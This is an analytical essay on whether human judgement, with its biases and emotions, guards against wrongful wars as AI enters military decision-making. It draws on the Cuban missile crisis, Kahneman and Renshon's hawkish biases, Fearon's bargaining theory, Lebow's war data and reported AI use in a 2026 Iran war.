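# Human judgement and automation in the decision to go to war: is human irrationality a safeguard?

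## How decisions to go to war are made, and where machines enter

Machines already help armed forces detect attacks and sort intelligence. They may eventually advise governments on whether to go to war, or may start fighting without a government's decision. The question is whether humans should still make the final decision, given how often they are wrong about war.

Scholars call a state's decision to begin an armed conflict or use armed force the resort to force, and distinguish it from how the state then fights. Most public debate about military artificial intelligence (AI) is about tools used in the fighting, such as autonomous weapons and software that picks targets. In *Computer says, “war”*, the introduction to a journal issue on the subject, Erskine and Miller (2026) argue for more attention to the earlier decision, where a mistake can do greater harm.

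The Charter of the United Nations forbids states to use force against each other, but lets them defend themselves against an armed attack. *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality* (Roscini, 2026) explains that several scholars extend this right to an imminent attack, meaning one that is unavoidable and so close that no time remains for anything but force. Other scholars dispute this. Either way, much of the legal case for a war depends on whether an attack is under way or about to come, which is a judgement of fact. Roscini thinks that AI may help with that judgement, but doubts that anyone could write code for the further legal tests of whether force is necessary and whether the response is proportionate.

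### From the sensor to the order

A decision to use force passes through several hands, and a person can interrupt it at each of them.

| Link | What happens there | How a person can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Radars, satellites, wiretaps and spies pick something up | An operator reports a fault instead of an attack |
| Assessment | Analysts work out what it means and what the other side intends | An analyst rejects the reading or asks for a second source |
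| Advice | Ministers, generals and intelligence chiefs set out options | An adviser argues against force |
| Leader | A president, prime minister or cabinet chooses | The leader says no, or waits |
| Order | Staff turn the choice into instructions for units | An officer questions whether the order is genuine or lawful |
| Execution | Crews fire, fly or sail | A crew refuses, or a commander recalls it |

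To countermand a conclusion or order is to refuse or reverse it, whether it comes from a system, a procedure or a superior. A person's chance of doing so depends on when they act. People involved before the leader decides can contest the information, but the leader may go ahead regardless. Those who act after the decision usually have to disobey to stop the process. The number of people involved also varies a great deal. In the United States, the president alone has the authority to order the use of nuclear weapons, so no adviser's objection binds him, and a warning of incoming missiles may leave him only minutes to hear one.

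The American decision to attack Iran in February 2026 followed the slow version of the chain. According to The Irish Times' *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026), Israel's prime minister, Binyamin Netanyahu, came to the White House on 11 February and argued confidently that Iran's missile programme would be gone in a few weeks, that its government would be too weak to close the Strait of Hormuz, and that an uprising might topple it. US analysts assessed these claims overnight. They reported the next day that American forces could kill Iran's supreme leader and cripple its power to threaten its neighbours, but that the predictions of an uprising and a new secular government were detached from reality. The director of the CIA called the scenarios for regime change "farcical". Almost all the sceptics then deferred to President Trump, who was sure the war would be quick, with Vice-President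 Vance the exception. NDTV's *Tulsi Gabbard 'Predicted' Iran War Course Even Before Trump Greenlit It* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Trump's intelligence chief had also warned him, days before he decided, that Iran would rush to close the strait and would strike US forces.

The bombing began on 28 February. Nine months later the war was still going and the strait was effectively under blockade. O'Neill (2026), in *Iran, Trump, and the Misapplied Label of Intelligence Failure*, attributes the failure to the president's decision-making, not to the analysis. The account of the meetings may not be fully reliable, because it rests on anonymous interviews and officials have reason to remember voicing their doubts about an unpopular war more strongly than they did. But if the account is broadly right, the assessment was sound and the people who might have pressed it on the president gave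 way. Using a more accurate machine to make the assessment would have changed nothing unless the president had trusted it more than he trusted his analysts.

In other cases the assessment itself is wrong, either as a false alarm or as a miss. A false alarm is a warning of attack when there is no attack, for example when radar shows a flock of geese as missiles. A miss is a real attack that nobody detects, or that somebody detects but nobody believes, for example when the duty general takes the missiles on the screen for an exercise. Engineers have to choose how strong a signal must be before the alarm sounds, so they can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

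### Two routes for machines

Erskine and Miller see two ways for AI to enter this chain directly. One is automated self-defence, in which a system detects an attack and responds with force without a person approving it. Their examples are an automatic response to a cyber attack, and two rival states' underwater or aerial drones reacting to each other until they are fighting without orders from anyone.

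Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, lists ways this could go wrong in a policy report prepared by Erskine, *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (2025). Developers may have trained the system badly, another state may have poisoned its data, or two systems may interact in ways that neither side intended. In one of her scenarios, an autonomous underwater vehicle cannot tell what a warning shot means, whereas a human captain would know that the miss was deliberate.

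Limited automated defence has existed for years. Roscini gives the example of Iron Dome, Israel's rocket defence system, which uses some AI to analyse threats, decide on interceptions and time the launches. Shooting down a rocket over one's own town does not start a war, but a system that responded by striking the launch site might well do so. Systems that strike back are the ones at issue here.

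How much control people keep over such a system depends on what it does when they give no instruction. A system with a human in the loop acts only when a person orders it to. For example, an air-defence battery displays an approaching aircraft and holds fire until an officer presses a button. A system with a human on the loop acts unless a person stops it, so the same battery would fire after ten seconds unless the officer pressed a different button. An alert and certain officer can get the same result from either arrangement, but if she freezes or cannot decide, the battery fires only if she is on the loop.

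The other route is decision support, software that gives people assessments, predictions or recommendations and leaves the decision to them. Roscini divides it into descriptive, predictive and prescriptive tools. If a neighbour is massing tanks, a descriptive tool maps them, a predictive tool puts the chance of an invasion at, say, 70 per cent, and a prescriptive tool recommends bombing the bridges they would cross. Each successive type takes over more of the work that analysts and advisers used to do.

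It is hard to say, even in principle, whether such advice would lead to more wars or fewer. Harper, who heads research at the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights, notes that states weigh the law, their reputation, public feeling, the reaction of allies and their likely losses before they fight. An accurate forecast from software might dissuade a government from a war it could not win, or from one it wanted for revenge. It might also show an expansionist government which of its neighbours it could beat, so the effect would depend on the aims of the government using the forecast.

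The two routes also differ less than their definitions suggest. Benjamin Zala of Monash University, writing in the same policy report as Deeks, distinguishes automating the use of a weapon from informing the people who decide whether to use it. He wants governments to examine AI in early warning as well as in launch orders. His point matters most when time is short. A leader with a few minutes and one screen is formally free to decide, but knows only what the warning system displays. Erskine and Miller fear that leaders in that position would endorse outputs they can neither understand nor check, especially because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it.

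### What machines do today

Much of what the public knows about AI in war in 2026 comes from the fighting in Iran. US forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which merges intelligence from many sources and proposes targets. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) reports more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 within 38 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said that AI had cut work that once took hours or days to seconds. Claude, Anthropic's language model, ran inside Maven. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites press reports that the system suggested hundreds of targets with coordinates, ranked them, recommended weapons and evaluated the legal grounds for a strike.

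In March, Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) said it was unclear how, and how extensively, US forces were using AI tools. The Business Times' *Claude AI helped bomb Iran. But how, exactly?* (2026) repeats a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations. It adds that nobody has disclosed what those terms meant in practice.

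A strike on a school in the city of Minab on the first day of the Iran war shows how an error can travel down the chain. According to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 156 civilians died, 120 of them children, and media reports blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not published its own inquiry, so it is unknown how much the software was to blame.

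All of this concerns how a war was fought after a president had chosen it, but it also bears on the choice. Leaders ask for intelligence assessments and simulated battles before they decide as well as after. A force that strikes 1,000 targets in a day must have most of the list ready beforehand, so the software helps shape the option the leader is considering. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that the targeting systems do not address whether more and faster strikes bring strategic success, and that leaders have confused the two. If he is right, software that makes no recommendation about going to war can still make a war look easier than it is.

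American plans extend AI further up the chain of command. In its January AI strategy, the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense is now called, announced a project named Agent Network to support decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and another to speed up simulation. It has since launched Agent Network with three regional commands. The department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* states that the purpose is to shorten the time between receiving intelligence and giving commanders their options. Neither document mentions advising a president on whether to start a war.

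The direct use of AI in decisions to go to war is still a forecast. Erskine and Miller (2024), in *AI and the Decision to Go to War*, described AI's effect on these decisions as limited and indirect. In their 2026 article, the established uses are still indirect and consist of collecting and analysing intelligence. They call more direct use "imminent and inevitable", but later concede that it "remains speculative". Their reasons are that AI has spread through other fields, that states fear falling behind their rivals and that technology companies now court military customers. These are good reasons to expect demand, but they are not evidence of use. The closest evidence is a set of reported trials in which contractors, some of them working with US special forces, used software to predict an adversary's attacks. Predicting an attack is some way short of recommending a war. However, governments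 deliberate about war in secret, so the lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that none exists.

### Four meanings of "irrational"

Both sides of the argument about human judgement call people irrational, and they often mean different things by it. Four meanings need separate names.

A choice is *self-defeating* if the person making it expects, by their own aims and estimates, to do worse than they would with another option. The usual test is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option and compare the totals. A judgement is *biased* if it consistently errs in the same direction, as when a general staff always expects a short war. The bias is hawkish if it makes force look better than the evidence warrants. An act is *emotional* if fear, anger, pride or pity drives it. A grudge and a calculation can both lead to the same act. Harper,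 for example, traces Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 partly to Saddam Hussein's old grievance over two islands and partly to Kuwait's refusal to forgive a debt of 14 billion dollars. An act is *rule-breaking* if it departs from a rule, an order or an earlier commitment.

An invented case shows how these can differ. A cabinet has adopted a rule that if the neighbour's troops cross the border river, the air force bombs their bases the same day. One night forty soldiers cross. The prime minister, whose son is serving near the river, is frightened. She calls off the bombers and telephones the neighbour's government.

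She has broken the rule and acted from fear. But suppose she thinks there is a one in ten chance that the crossing opens an invasion. If it does, bombing now would save 5,000 lives; if it does not, bombing would start a war that kills 3,000 people. By her own figures, bombing would save 500 lives on average (0.1 × 5,000) and lose 2,700 (0.9 × 3,000), so her refusal to bomb was not self-defeating. A calm minister who shared her estimate and followed the rule would have bombed, which was the worse choice.

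Suppose that the one in ten was wishful thinking and that the evidence pointed to one in two. The raid would then save 2,500 lives on average and cause 1,500 deaths. She still chose the best option by her own estimate, but that estimate was biased and led her to the wrong decision. If the neighbour learns that the rule does not bind her, it may also deter him less the next time. If the calculation includes enough future crossings, holding back could be self-defeating after all.

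## The case for a person who can refuse

Supporters of human control want someone to be able to do what the prime minister did when she broke her cabinet's rule and called off the bombers. The argument for keeping a person in that position has four premises.

1. Automated conclusions about using force will sometimes be wrong, and sometimes monstrous.
2. A person who has to approve them can notice this.
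3. That person can refuse, and the refusal stops the attack.
4. A wrongful refusal costs less than a wrongful war.

If all four hold, a state that keeps such a person should suffer less harm over many decisions than one that lets the machine act alone.

The argument needs the fourth premise because people refuse sound conclusions as well as bad ones. Suppose a wrongful war does ten times the harm of a wrongful refusal. Then someone who blocks nine justified responses for every mistaken one still prevents slightly more harm than they cause.

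There is some reason to expect a mistaken attack to do much more harm than a mistaken refusal. A government that refuses can often reconsider later, but it cannot call back a missile. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, made a related point in Errol Morris's 2003 documentary *The Fog of War*. He said that commanders make mistakes that kill thousands of people and try to learn from them, but that nuclear weapons allow no learning period, because one mistake destroys nations. The argument is weaker when an enemy attack is real and waiting lets it succeed, because a government that disbelieves a true warning of invasion may permanently lose territory.

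Sound reasoning can also lead to a monstrous conclusion. In October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. After the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove them, General Curtis LeMay, the head of the US Air Force, told President Kennedy that America had lost and should attack anyway. By McNamara's account, LeMay believed that nuclear war with the Soviet Union was inevitable and that it was better to fight while the American advantage, then about seventeen to one, was at its greatest. The inference is hard to fault if you accept both beliefs, and software given them as inputs might well recommend the same thing. Kennedy did not attack. But LeMay was a person too, so the episode is better evidence for giving somebody the power to refuse than for preferring people to machines.

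### Calculation and judgement

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought that some conclusions were unacceptable however well a machine had computed them. In the mid-1960s he wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by rephrasing users' typed statements as questions. He was startled that users confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy with it. In the preface and introduction to his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, reprinted in the magazine Computers and People (1976), he argues that people and machines think differently, and that computers ought not to do certain tasks even if they can. University of St Andrews notes headed *What computers shouldn’t do* list battlefield planning among his examples, along with law cases and psychotherapy.

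Weizenbaum distinguished deciding from choosing. Deciding is computation, in which a procedure applies a ranking rule to the options and data and returns an answer. Choosing is the product of judgement, which can include emotions and other non-mathematical factors, according to the Social Science Research Council's summary of *Computer Power and Human Reason*. In the border river example, multiplying 5,000 lives by one in ten is calculation. It takes judgement to settle whether the lives of the neighbour's soldiers count the same as those of one's own civilians, or whether a calculation is the right method at all. *The Limits of Computation*, an article comparing ELIZA with recent chatbots, quotes Weizenbaum's view that computers may reach "correct" decisions in some legal or psychiatric cases, but always "on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

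Weizenbaum based this on the claim that a computer acquires its knowledge of the world differently from a person, so its intelligence will always be alien to ours in some human affairs. He did not assume that computers would be stupid. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), which answered a hostile review by one of the founders of AI research, he repeated that he saw no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer might reach. His claim about alien intelligence may be true, but it does not establish whether such an intelligence would start more wars.

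A further difficulty, which Weizenbaum partly saw, is that putting a person at the desk does not guarantee that they will exercise judgement in his sense. His main examples of calculation displacing judgement in war are about people. He quotes the political theorist Hannah Arendt on Pentagon policymakers who prided themselves on being rational and looked for formulas to predict political events. She wrote that they calculated instead of judging. The University of St Andrews' notes on *Computer Power and Human Reason* retell his story of scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam. They recognised that the bombing was monstrous and were free to object to it, but they felt that a moral objection would not be enough, so they suggested the widespread use of landmines instead.

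The historian Philipp Sarasin (2022), in *Schlecht gealtert* ("Aged badly"), finds the book contradictory for insisting that computers understand nothing yet have power over human reason. He does not see why people should surrender their reason to a tool just because they do not know how it works, which is true of many tools. Whether they do so is a matter for experiment. He also reports the novelist Stanisław Lem's objection that the danger lay in global structures of power, not in the technology. The American decision to attack Iran fits Lem's view rather well, since the analysts' judgement was apparently sound but they had no power to stop the attack.

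### What a person might add

"Judgement" is too broad a term to test because it covers at least four things a person might contribute, and designers could build some of them into a machine.

The most straightforward reason for a person to refuse is knowing something the system does not. On 27 October 1962 Kennedy had two messages from Moscow, a conciliatory one offering to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba, and a later, more threatening one. Tommy Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow who had at times stayed with Khrushchev and his wife, urged him to answer the first. Kennedy replied that this would get them nowhere. Thompson told the president he was wrong, because Khrushchev cared about being able to say that he had saved Cuba from invasion. McNamara thought events proved Thompson right. His account leaves out Kennedy's secret promise to withdraw American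 missiles from Turkey, which probably also helped, so Thompson's insight may have mattered less than McNamara suggests.

Thompson's advice was not irrational in any of the four senses. An analyst could give a machine part of what he knew by loading every cable he sent, and developers already train language models on far more written history than any diplomat has read. The machine would still lack whatever he learned as a house guest and never wrote down. But few people who review a warning have stayed with the enemy's leader, and an officer at a console may well have less information to draw on than the software.

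A person may also doubt whether the system's model fits the situation. On the first day of the crisis, McNamara told Kennedy that they needed a plan for an air strike, then said he did not know what kind of world they would live in after striking Cuba, or how they would stop. The CIA had reported that the Soviet warheads had not yet arrived. Thirty years later, at a meeting in Havana, McNamara learned that 162 had been on the island, 90 of them tactical weapons. Any estimate of the harm from an invasion that relied on the CIA's report would have been far too low, and checking the arithmetic would not have revealed the error. McNamara could hesitate without knowing about the warheads if he suspected that the plan left something out.

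Doubt of this kind is not irrational either, unless the procedure requires people to act on the estimate, in which case doubt leads them to break the rules. Engineers can build some of this doubt into a machine by having it flag readings unlike the data it learned from. That should help with a strange radar return, but much less with a false input that looks ordinary, such as the CIA's report. A human reviewer also needs reasoning to examine. Weizenbaum warned in 1972 that people would have no basis for challenging "what the machine says", since it would offer no theory to agree or disagree with. An officer who sees only "attack, 70 per cent" can feel uneasy, but has no particular step to question.

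Fear and reluctance to kill are emotional, and critics of human control usually count them as defects. In *AI, war and (in)humanity* (2025), an essay for the International Committee of the Red Cross, the lawyer Joanna Wilson counts them as a strength. She grants that emotions can lead to revenge killings, calculated cruelty and failure to follow legitimate orders. But she argues that emotions are also "an important check on violence", because they produce empathy and caution, which help people see what is particular about a case. She thinks military decisions should be difficult. She also argues that replacing people would not make decisions more reliable, because nobody can fully explain or predict what opaque AI systems will do.

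That last argument shows at most that machines are no better than people. It does not show that emotions restrain people more often than they inflame them, and Wilson gives no evidence on how often each happens. She is also writing mainly about decisions made during a war, such as whom to target. A leader deciding whether to start one is usually far from anyone who will die, and may be more afraid of looking weak.

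McNamara's work in the Second World War offers a rare measurement of fear holding back violence. He helped to analyse American bombing raids on Germany and found that 20 per cent of the planes turned round before reaching their targets. The crews had to write down their reasons, which the analysts concluded were mostly excuses made by men who were afraid. The danger was real. About 4 per cent of the planes were lost on each mission, so a plane had a 36 per cent chance of surviving a full tour of 25 missions (0.96 multiplied by itself 25 times). Turning back was emotional and against orders, but it was hardly self-defeating for a man who wanted to live. The abort rate dropped overnight when LeMay, then a colonel, announced that he would fly in the lead plane and court-martial any crew that took off and failed to go over the target.

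Fear did stop some bombing, but the crews feared for themselves, not for the people below, and one threat from a commander was enough to overcome it. As far as anyone knows, a machine cannot be frightened. Its designers can get some of the same effect by programming it to require stronger evidence before it recommends force, or to give deaths more weight. A commander could later relax those settings, much as LeMay overrode his crews' fear.

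The last contribution is willingness to disobey. Disobedience breaks rules by definition, but the person who disobeys may be calm and correct. Machines can refuse too. Developers train language models to decline certain requests, and an engineer could fit a launch system with a lock that stays shut until a second sensor confirms the attack. But in those cases somebody has decided beforehand what the machine should refuse. A disobedient officer can refuse in a situation that nobody foresaw, for reasons that nobody approved. Armed forces are unlikely to want this from a machine, because a system that can reject a bad order on its own grounds can also reject a good one. They have the same worry about officers, which is why they punish disobedience. But officers vary, so an order that passes through several hands may reach one who refuses, whereas identical copies of a program that receive the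 same input will tend to respond the same way.

### Rational leaders in October 1962

McNamara's best-known remark about the missile crisis seems to support the case for human judgement. He told Morris that Kennedy, Khrushchev and Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, were all rational, and said, "Rational individuals came that close to total destruction of their societies." The film puts this under the heading "Rationality will not save us". If intelligent leaders who reasoned well nearly destroyed their countries, something other than reason must have saved them, and a machine that only reasoned well might be no safer.

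McNamara himself said that luck had saved them, and researchers who worked with him on the crisis agree in *Robert S. McNamara* (2017) that luck was essential. His remark supports the modest claim that sound reasoning from each side's aims and information does not guarantee that anybody survives. It does not imply that less rational leaders would have done better, or that people are safer than machines, since luck is not unique to people.

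It also uses "rational" in a very thin sense. In Havana, Castro told McNamara that he had known about the warheads and had recommended using them if the Americans attacked, although Cuba would have been totally destroyed. That advice can be called rational only if Castro cared about something more than his country's survival, and then only in the sense that it was not self-defeating. A machine with the same priorities could have given the same advice. This supports Weizenbaum's view that calculation cannot settle what is worth caring about, but it gives no reason to expect a human leader to care about the right things.

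In an interview held by the National Security Archive, McNamara gave the leaders more credit. He again partly credited luck, but he also called the crisis the best managed since the Second World War, and said that Kennedy and Khrushchev were wise because each acted to lower the risk of a confrontation even as events slipped out of their control. This is better evidence for human judgement than the famous remark. But McNamara was assessing a crisis he had helped to manage, and Kennedy had thirteen days and an adviser willing to contradict him. In the film, by contrast, McNamara describes 2,500 warheads on fifteen-minute alert, ready for launch "by the decision of one human being", and he mentions that lone decision-maker as part of the danger.

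### What the argument needs

The four premises can all be true of one well-placed person in favourable circumstances, but whether they support human control in general depends on several factual questions.

The person has to have some independence from the machine. A second opinion adds little if the same false report misleads them both, which engineers call a common-cause error. The CIA's mistake about the warheads reached everyone around Kennedy, and while McNamara hesitated, LeMay wanted to attack. The person also has to be better than chance at telling bad conclusions from good ones. Someone who refuses a third of recommendations at random will block the same share of true warnings as false ones. Whether that does any good depends on how common false warnings are and how much worse a wrongful war is than a wrongful refusal. Finally, the refusal has to take effect, so the person needs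 enough time to think and a position in which a superior cannot simply replace them for refusing.

The argument also assumes that when the two disagree, the machine recommends force and the person refuses. A leader with the last word can equally go to war when the machine advises against it, as Trump went to war despite his analysts' doubts. A government could prevent this by requiring both the leader and the machine to agree before it used force, but few leaders would let software veto their decisions. Without such a veto, the argument holds only if people overrule the machine to keep the peace more often, or in cases that matter more, than they overrule it to go to war.

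## The case that human war decisions are no safer

Critics of human control doubt that leaders overrule others mainly to keep the peace. They argue that people's errors about conflict tend to favour force, so leaders with the final say may cause more wars than they prevent. Much of their evidence comes from psychologists and political scientists who were trying to explain wars rather than compare people with machines. It is therefore much stronger evidence that leaders make mistakes than that software would avoid them.

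### Why hawks win arguments

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon claimed in *Why Hawks Win*, a 2007 magazine article, that almost all the known biases in decision-making favour conflict over concession. *Hawkish Biases* (2009) makes their argument more carefully. They argue that a leader advised by a hawk and a dove will tend to find the hawk more persuasive than he deserves, though they do not claim that the hawk is always wrong. They list seven biases that have this effect.

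The illusion of transparency is the tendency to overestimate how well other people can read one's intentions. In experiments, negotiators thought the other side understood their preferences better than it did. A government that means no harm may likewise assume that its rival knows this and do little to reassure it, even though the rival can see only its troops. In the Korean War, American-led United Nations forces advanced towards the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, with no intention of invading China. Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, insisted in his memoirs that the Chinese could not have thought the advance a threat. But China had warned that it would intervene if anyone other than South Koreans crossed the 38th parallel, which divided the two Koreas, and it sent almost 800,000 troops.

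More reassurance might not have kept China out of the war. In *Why Nations Still Fight*, the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow (2025) thinks it unlikely that any Chinese communist leadership would have stood aside while American forces occupied North Korea. If he is right, the American mistake was to advance without expecting to fight China.

Another bias is the tendency to gamble when the alternative is a certain loss. Most people would rather take a 90 per cent chance of losing $1,000 than a sure loss of $900, although the average loss is the same. With gains, most people do the reverse and take a sure $850 over a 90 per cent chance of winning $1,000. Under rational choice theory, people may be cautious or daring, but they should not switch between the two because the same final outcome is described as a loss instead of a gain. Kahneman and Renshon use the bias to explain why the losing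 side in a war fights on when it should settle.

It may also help to explain why some wars start. In 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil, and Japan's leaders attacked Pearl Harbor rather than give up much of what they had conquered in China. Giving it up would have been a certain and immediate loss, whereas if they fought, even against a far stronger country, they might keep everything.

The pseudo-certainty effect is people's tendency, in a two-stage decision, to ignore the first stage and treat an outcome as certain even though it depends on getting past that stage. Experimenters offered people a game with a 75 per cent chance of ending at once with nothing. Anyone who got past that stage would receive either a sure $30 or an 80 per cent chance of $45, but had to choose beforehand. About three-quarters chose the sure $30. When the experimenters offered the same odds in one step,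 as a 25 per cent chance of $30 or a 20 per cent chance of $45, most people preferred the chance of $45.

Kahneman and Renshon see the same mistake in Israel's debate about returning the Sinai Peninsula to Egypt in the 1970s. Israeli hawks pointed out that the land would be a great advantage if war came. Suppose, using invented numbers, that if Israel keeps the Sinai, it has a 40 per cent chance of another war and a 10 per cent chance of losing if there is one. If it returns the land, the chance of war falls to 10 per cent, but the chance of losing one rises to 20 per cent. A hawk who considers only the chance of losing a war would keep the land, even though the overall chance of fighting and losing is 4 per cent with it (0.4 × 0.1) and 2 per cent without it (0.1 × 0.2). Israel gave the Sinai back, and Kahneman and Renshon take the decades of peace that followed as strong evidence that the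 hawks were wrong. One good outcome cannot prove what the odds were, but the hawks' argument was faulty whatever the odds because it left out the chance of war.

If they are right, a leader checking a machine's advice would be too quick to accept a recommendation to attack and too quick to dismiss a recommendation to wait. That would undermine the case for giving a person the power to refuse, which depends on people being more likely to stop a bad war than to start one.

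The hawkish pattern is less firmly established than the individual biases. Kahneman and Renshon noticed it by chance while drawing up a list, found no deep reason for it and call it only "intriguing". The experiments behind the list did not involve conflict. Some of the biases can also favour peace. People tend to stick with what they have, as Harvard employees did when they kept their old health plans after better ones became available, and a leader whose country is at peace may prefer to keep it that way. Kahneman and Renshon use loss aversion to explain why leaders refuse concessions, but it could also discourage an attack, which puts at risk things a country already has. They concede that leaders can be too optimistic about negotiation, and that politicians in the 1930s were wrong to excuse Hitler's conduct as a reaction to Germany's treatment after the First World War. The hawkish lean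 is most plausible between states that already distrust each other, although that is where most decisions about war arise.

### Overconfidence and bargaining

Overconfidence is the one hawkish bias that researchers have tested in something resembling a war. Dominic Johnson, Rose McDermott and colleagues tested it in *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006), an experiment that Kahneman and Renshon describe. They paid people from around Cambridge, Massachusetts, not all of them students, to run imaginary countries, and promised a bonus for winning. Before the game, each player ranked themselves against the others. In each of six rounds, players chose whether to negotiate, threaten, fight, surrender or do nothing, and divided their country's wealth between the military, infrastructure and cash. No single strategy was best, so a player could win without fighting.

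If the players had judged themselves accurately, their average ranking of themselves would have been in the middle of the field. They generally ranked themselves too highly, and those who launched unprovoked attacks were especially likely to be overconfident. The link between overconfidence and attacks was statistically significant only among men, and it doesn't show that overconfidence causes attacks, because people who like attacking may talk themselves into expecting to win. The players also risked only a bonus and had no cabinet or general staff to restrain them. But expertise may not reduce overconfidence much. In another experiment, professional financial analysts making predictions in their own field were just as overconfident as students.

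Kahneman and Renshon say that wars generally happen when each side expects to win, or at least when the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 100 per cent. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained more exactly how such estimates lead to war. War destroys things, so both states should do better by agreeing in advance to a division that reflects the war's likely outcome.

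Suppose two states, A and B, dispute land worth 100. A has a 60 per cent chance of winning all of it in a war, which would cost each side 10. Fighting is worth 50 to A (60 − 10) and 30 to B (40 − 10), so both should prefer any deal that gives A between 50 and 70. Now suppose that A puts its own chance of winning at 75 per cent and B puts its own at 55 per cent. A will want at least 65 and B at least 45, which adds up to 110, so no division of the land will satisfy both. At these costs, a deal is possible if the two estimates add up to no more than 120 per cent, but here they add up to 130. A little overconfidence therefore need not cause a war, though it takes less to rule out a deal when the costs of war are lower.

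Fearon showed that fully rational states can still go to war, which is awkward for anyone who blames war on human irrationality. Each state knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and each has a reason to bluff, so they cannot settle the dispute by exchanging honest estimates. A declining state may also fight now because its rising rival cannot commit to honouring today's bargain once it is stronger. Fearon thought that disputes over something that cannot be divided might also lead to war, but less often. LeMay reasoned like a declining state when he wanted to fight the Soviet Union while America's advantage was greatest, and a machine with no feelings could reason the same way.

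Replacing a biased leader with an accurate calculator would therefore prevent some wars but not others, and it might not even benefit the state that made the change. *Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011) uses a computer model of competing states to argue that overconfidence can bring advantages, because overconfident states seize opportunities that accurate ones pass up. If that holds outside the model, governments may prefer an overconfident machine to an accurate one, which would harm everyone else.

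### How wars turn out for the states that start them

Lebow thinks that Fearon and other rationalists give leaders too much credit. For his book *Why Nations Fight* (2010), he compiled 94 wars since 1648 that involved great powers or states rising to that rank, and recorded who began each war, why, and how it ended. He writes in his 2025 book that the initiators won only about half of these wars militarily and achieved their political goals in about a quarter. In a summary for the website E-International Relations, he reported that standing, meaning a state's rank and the respect it receives, was a motive in 62 of the wars, and revenge in another 11.

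These motives can make the decision itself worse. Lebow's *The Past and Future of War* (2010) argues that people who seek honour accept more risk than others, and that an insult, especially from someone of lower rank, makes them angry. Angry leaders dismiss the risks and the advisers who warn of them. A machine has no honour to defend, although a government could instruct it to value national prestige. Fighting for prestige is also not self-defeating if prestige is what the leader most wants.

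In his 2025 book, Lebow examines all significant uses of armed force between states since 1945 and finds miscalculation in nearly three-quarters of them. He says the information leaders needed was often available and they ignored it. He concludes that leaders "are at their least rational when considering the use of force".

Counts like these depend on many judgements. Lebow includes a conflict in the older list if it killed more than 1,000 people, a threshold he calls entirely arbitrary, though most scholars in the field use it. He also says the choice of dominant state is subjective. When he and a colleague ranked states by multiplying population by economic output, Russia came first from the early 1700s until 1895, though contemporaries saw France, and later Britain and Germany, as dominant. Motives are even harder to establish, since a king who wanted glory and feared his neighbour could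 truthfully have given either reason.

The low success rates also do not by themselves show that the decisions to start these wars were mistaken. Starting a war with a one in four chance of success is a good bet if the gain from success is more than three times the loss from failure, though few modern wars meet that condition.

The most important omission from a list of wars is the crises in which a leader considered force and decided against it. Lebow accepts that miscalculation can prevent wars, for instance when leaders overestimate an enemy, but he studies only the miscalculations that led to fighting. His figures show that people often judge badly when they start wars, but not how often people prevent them, which we would need to know to tell whether people are a safeguard.

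Lebow doubts that better procedures would help much, because the problem comes from assumptions that policymakers already hold and seldom state. Software would have the same problem, since somebody has to choose its assumptions.

### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Lebow counts Russia's invasion of Ukraine as a serious miscalculation. On 21 February 2022 President Vladimir Putin held a televised meeting of his Security Council, at which senior officials spoke in turn to support recognising two breakaway regions of Ukraine as independent. When Sergei Naryshkin, the head of foreign intelligence, stumbled over his answer, Putin made him say it again properly. The invasion began three days later. Airborne troops landed at an airfield near Kyiv on the first day, and the columns driving towards the capital included riot police, a sign that Russia expected to capture the city and then have to control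 crowds there. Within about six weeks Russia had withdrawn from around Kyiv, and years of fighting followed in the east and south.

Several hawkish biases fit Russia's decision to invade Ukraine. The plan was plainly overconfident. Kahneman and Renshon also suggest that people adjust quickly to gains and slowly to losses, so a state that has lost territory may go on treating its old borders as normal and take large risks to restore them. In July 2021, thirty years after Ukraine became independent, Putin argued in an essay that Russians and Ukrainians were one people. But nobody can confirm such a diagnosis from outside, and Kahneman and Renshon warn that explaining a leader's decision by these biases after the event is at best tentative.

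In *How States Think* (2023), John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato argue that most leaders are rational most of the time, including Putin in 2022 and Japan's leaders in 1941. They define a policy as rational if it rests on a credible theory of how the world works and emerges from real deliberation, whether or not it succeeds. They say that Putin saw a Ukraine inside NATO as an intolerable threat, that standard balance-of-power theories support such a fear, and that he was not acting alone. They count the American decision to invade Iraq in 2003 among the exceptions.

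Mearsheimer and Rosato are right that a bad outcome does not prove a bad decision, but their definition of rationality is undemanding. A credible theory about NATO may explain why Putin wanted to control Ukraine, but the invasion also depended on the belief that Ukraine would collapse, which the theory does not support. A meeting where officials agree on television is not deliberation either, although there may have been franker discussions in private. Even if their view is correct, it does little to support human control, because a rational leader is not much protection if rational leaders choose wars like this one.

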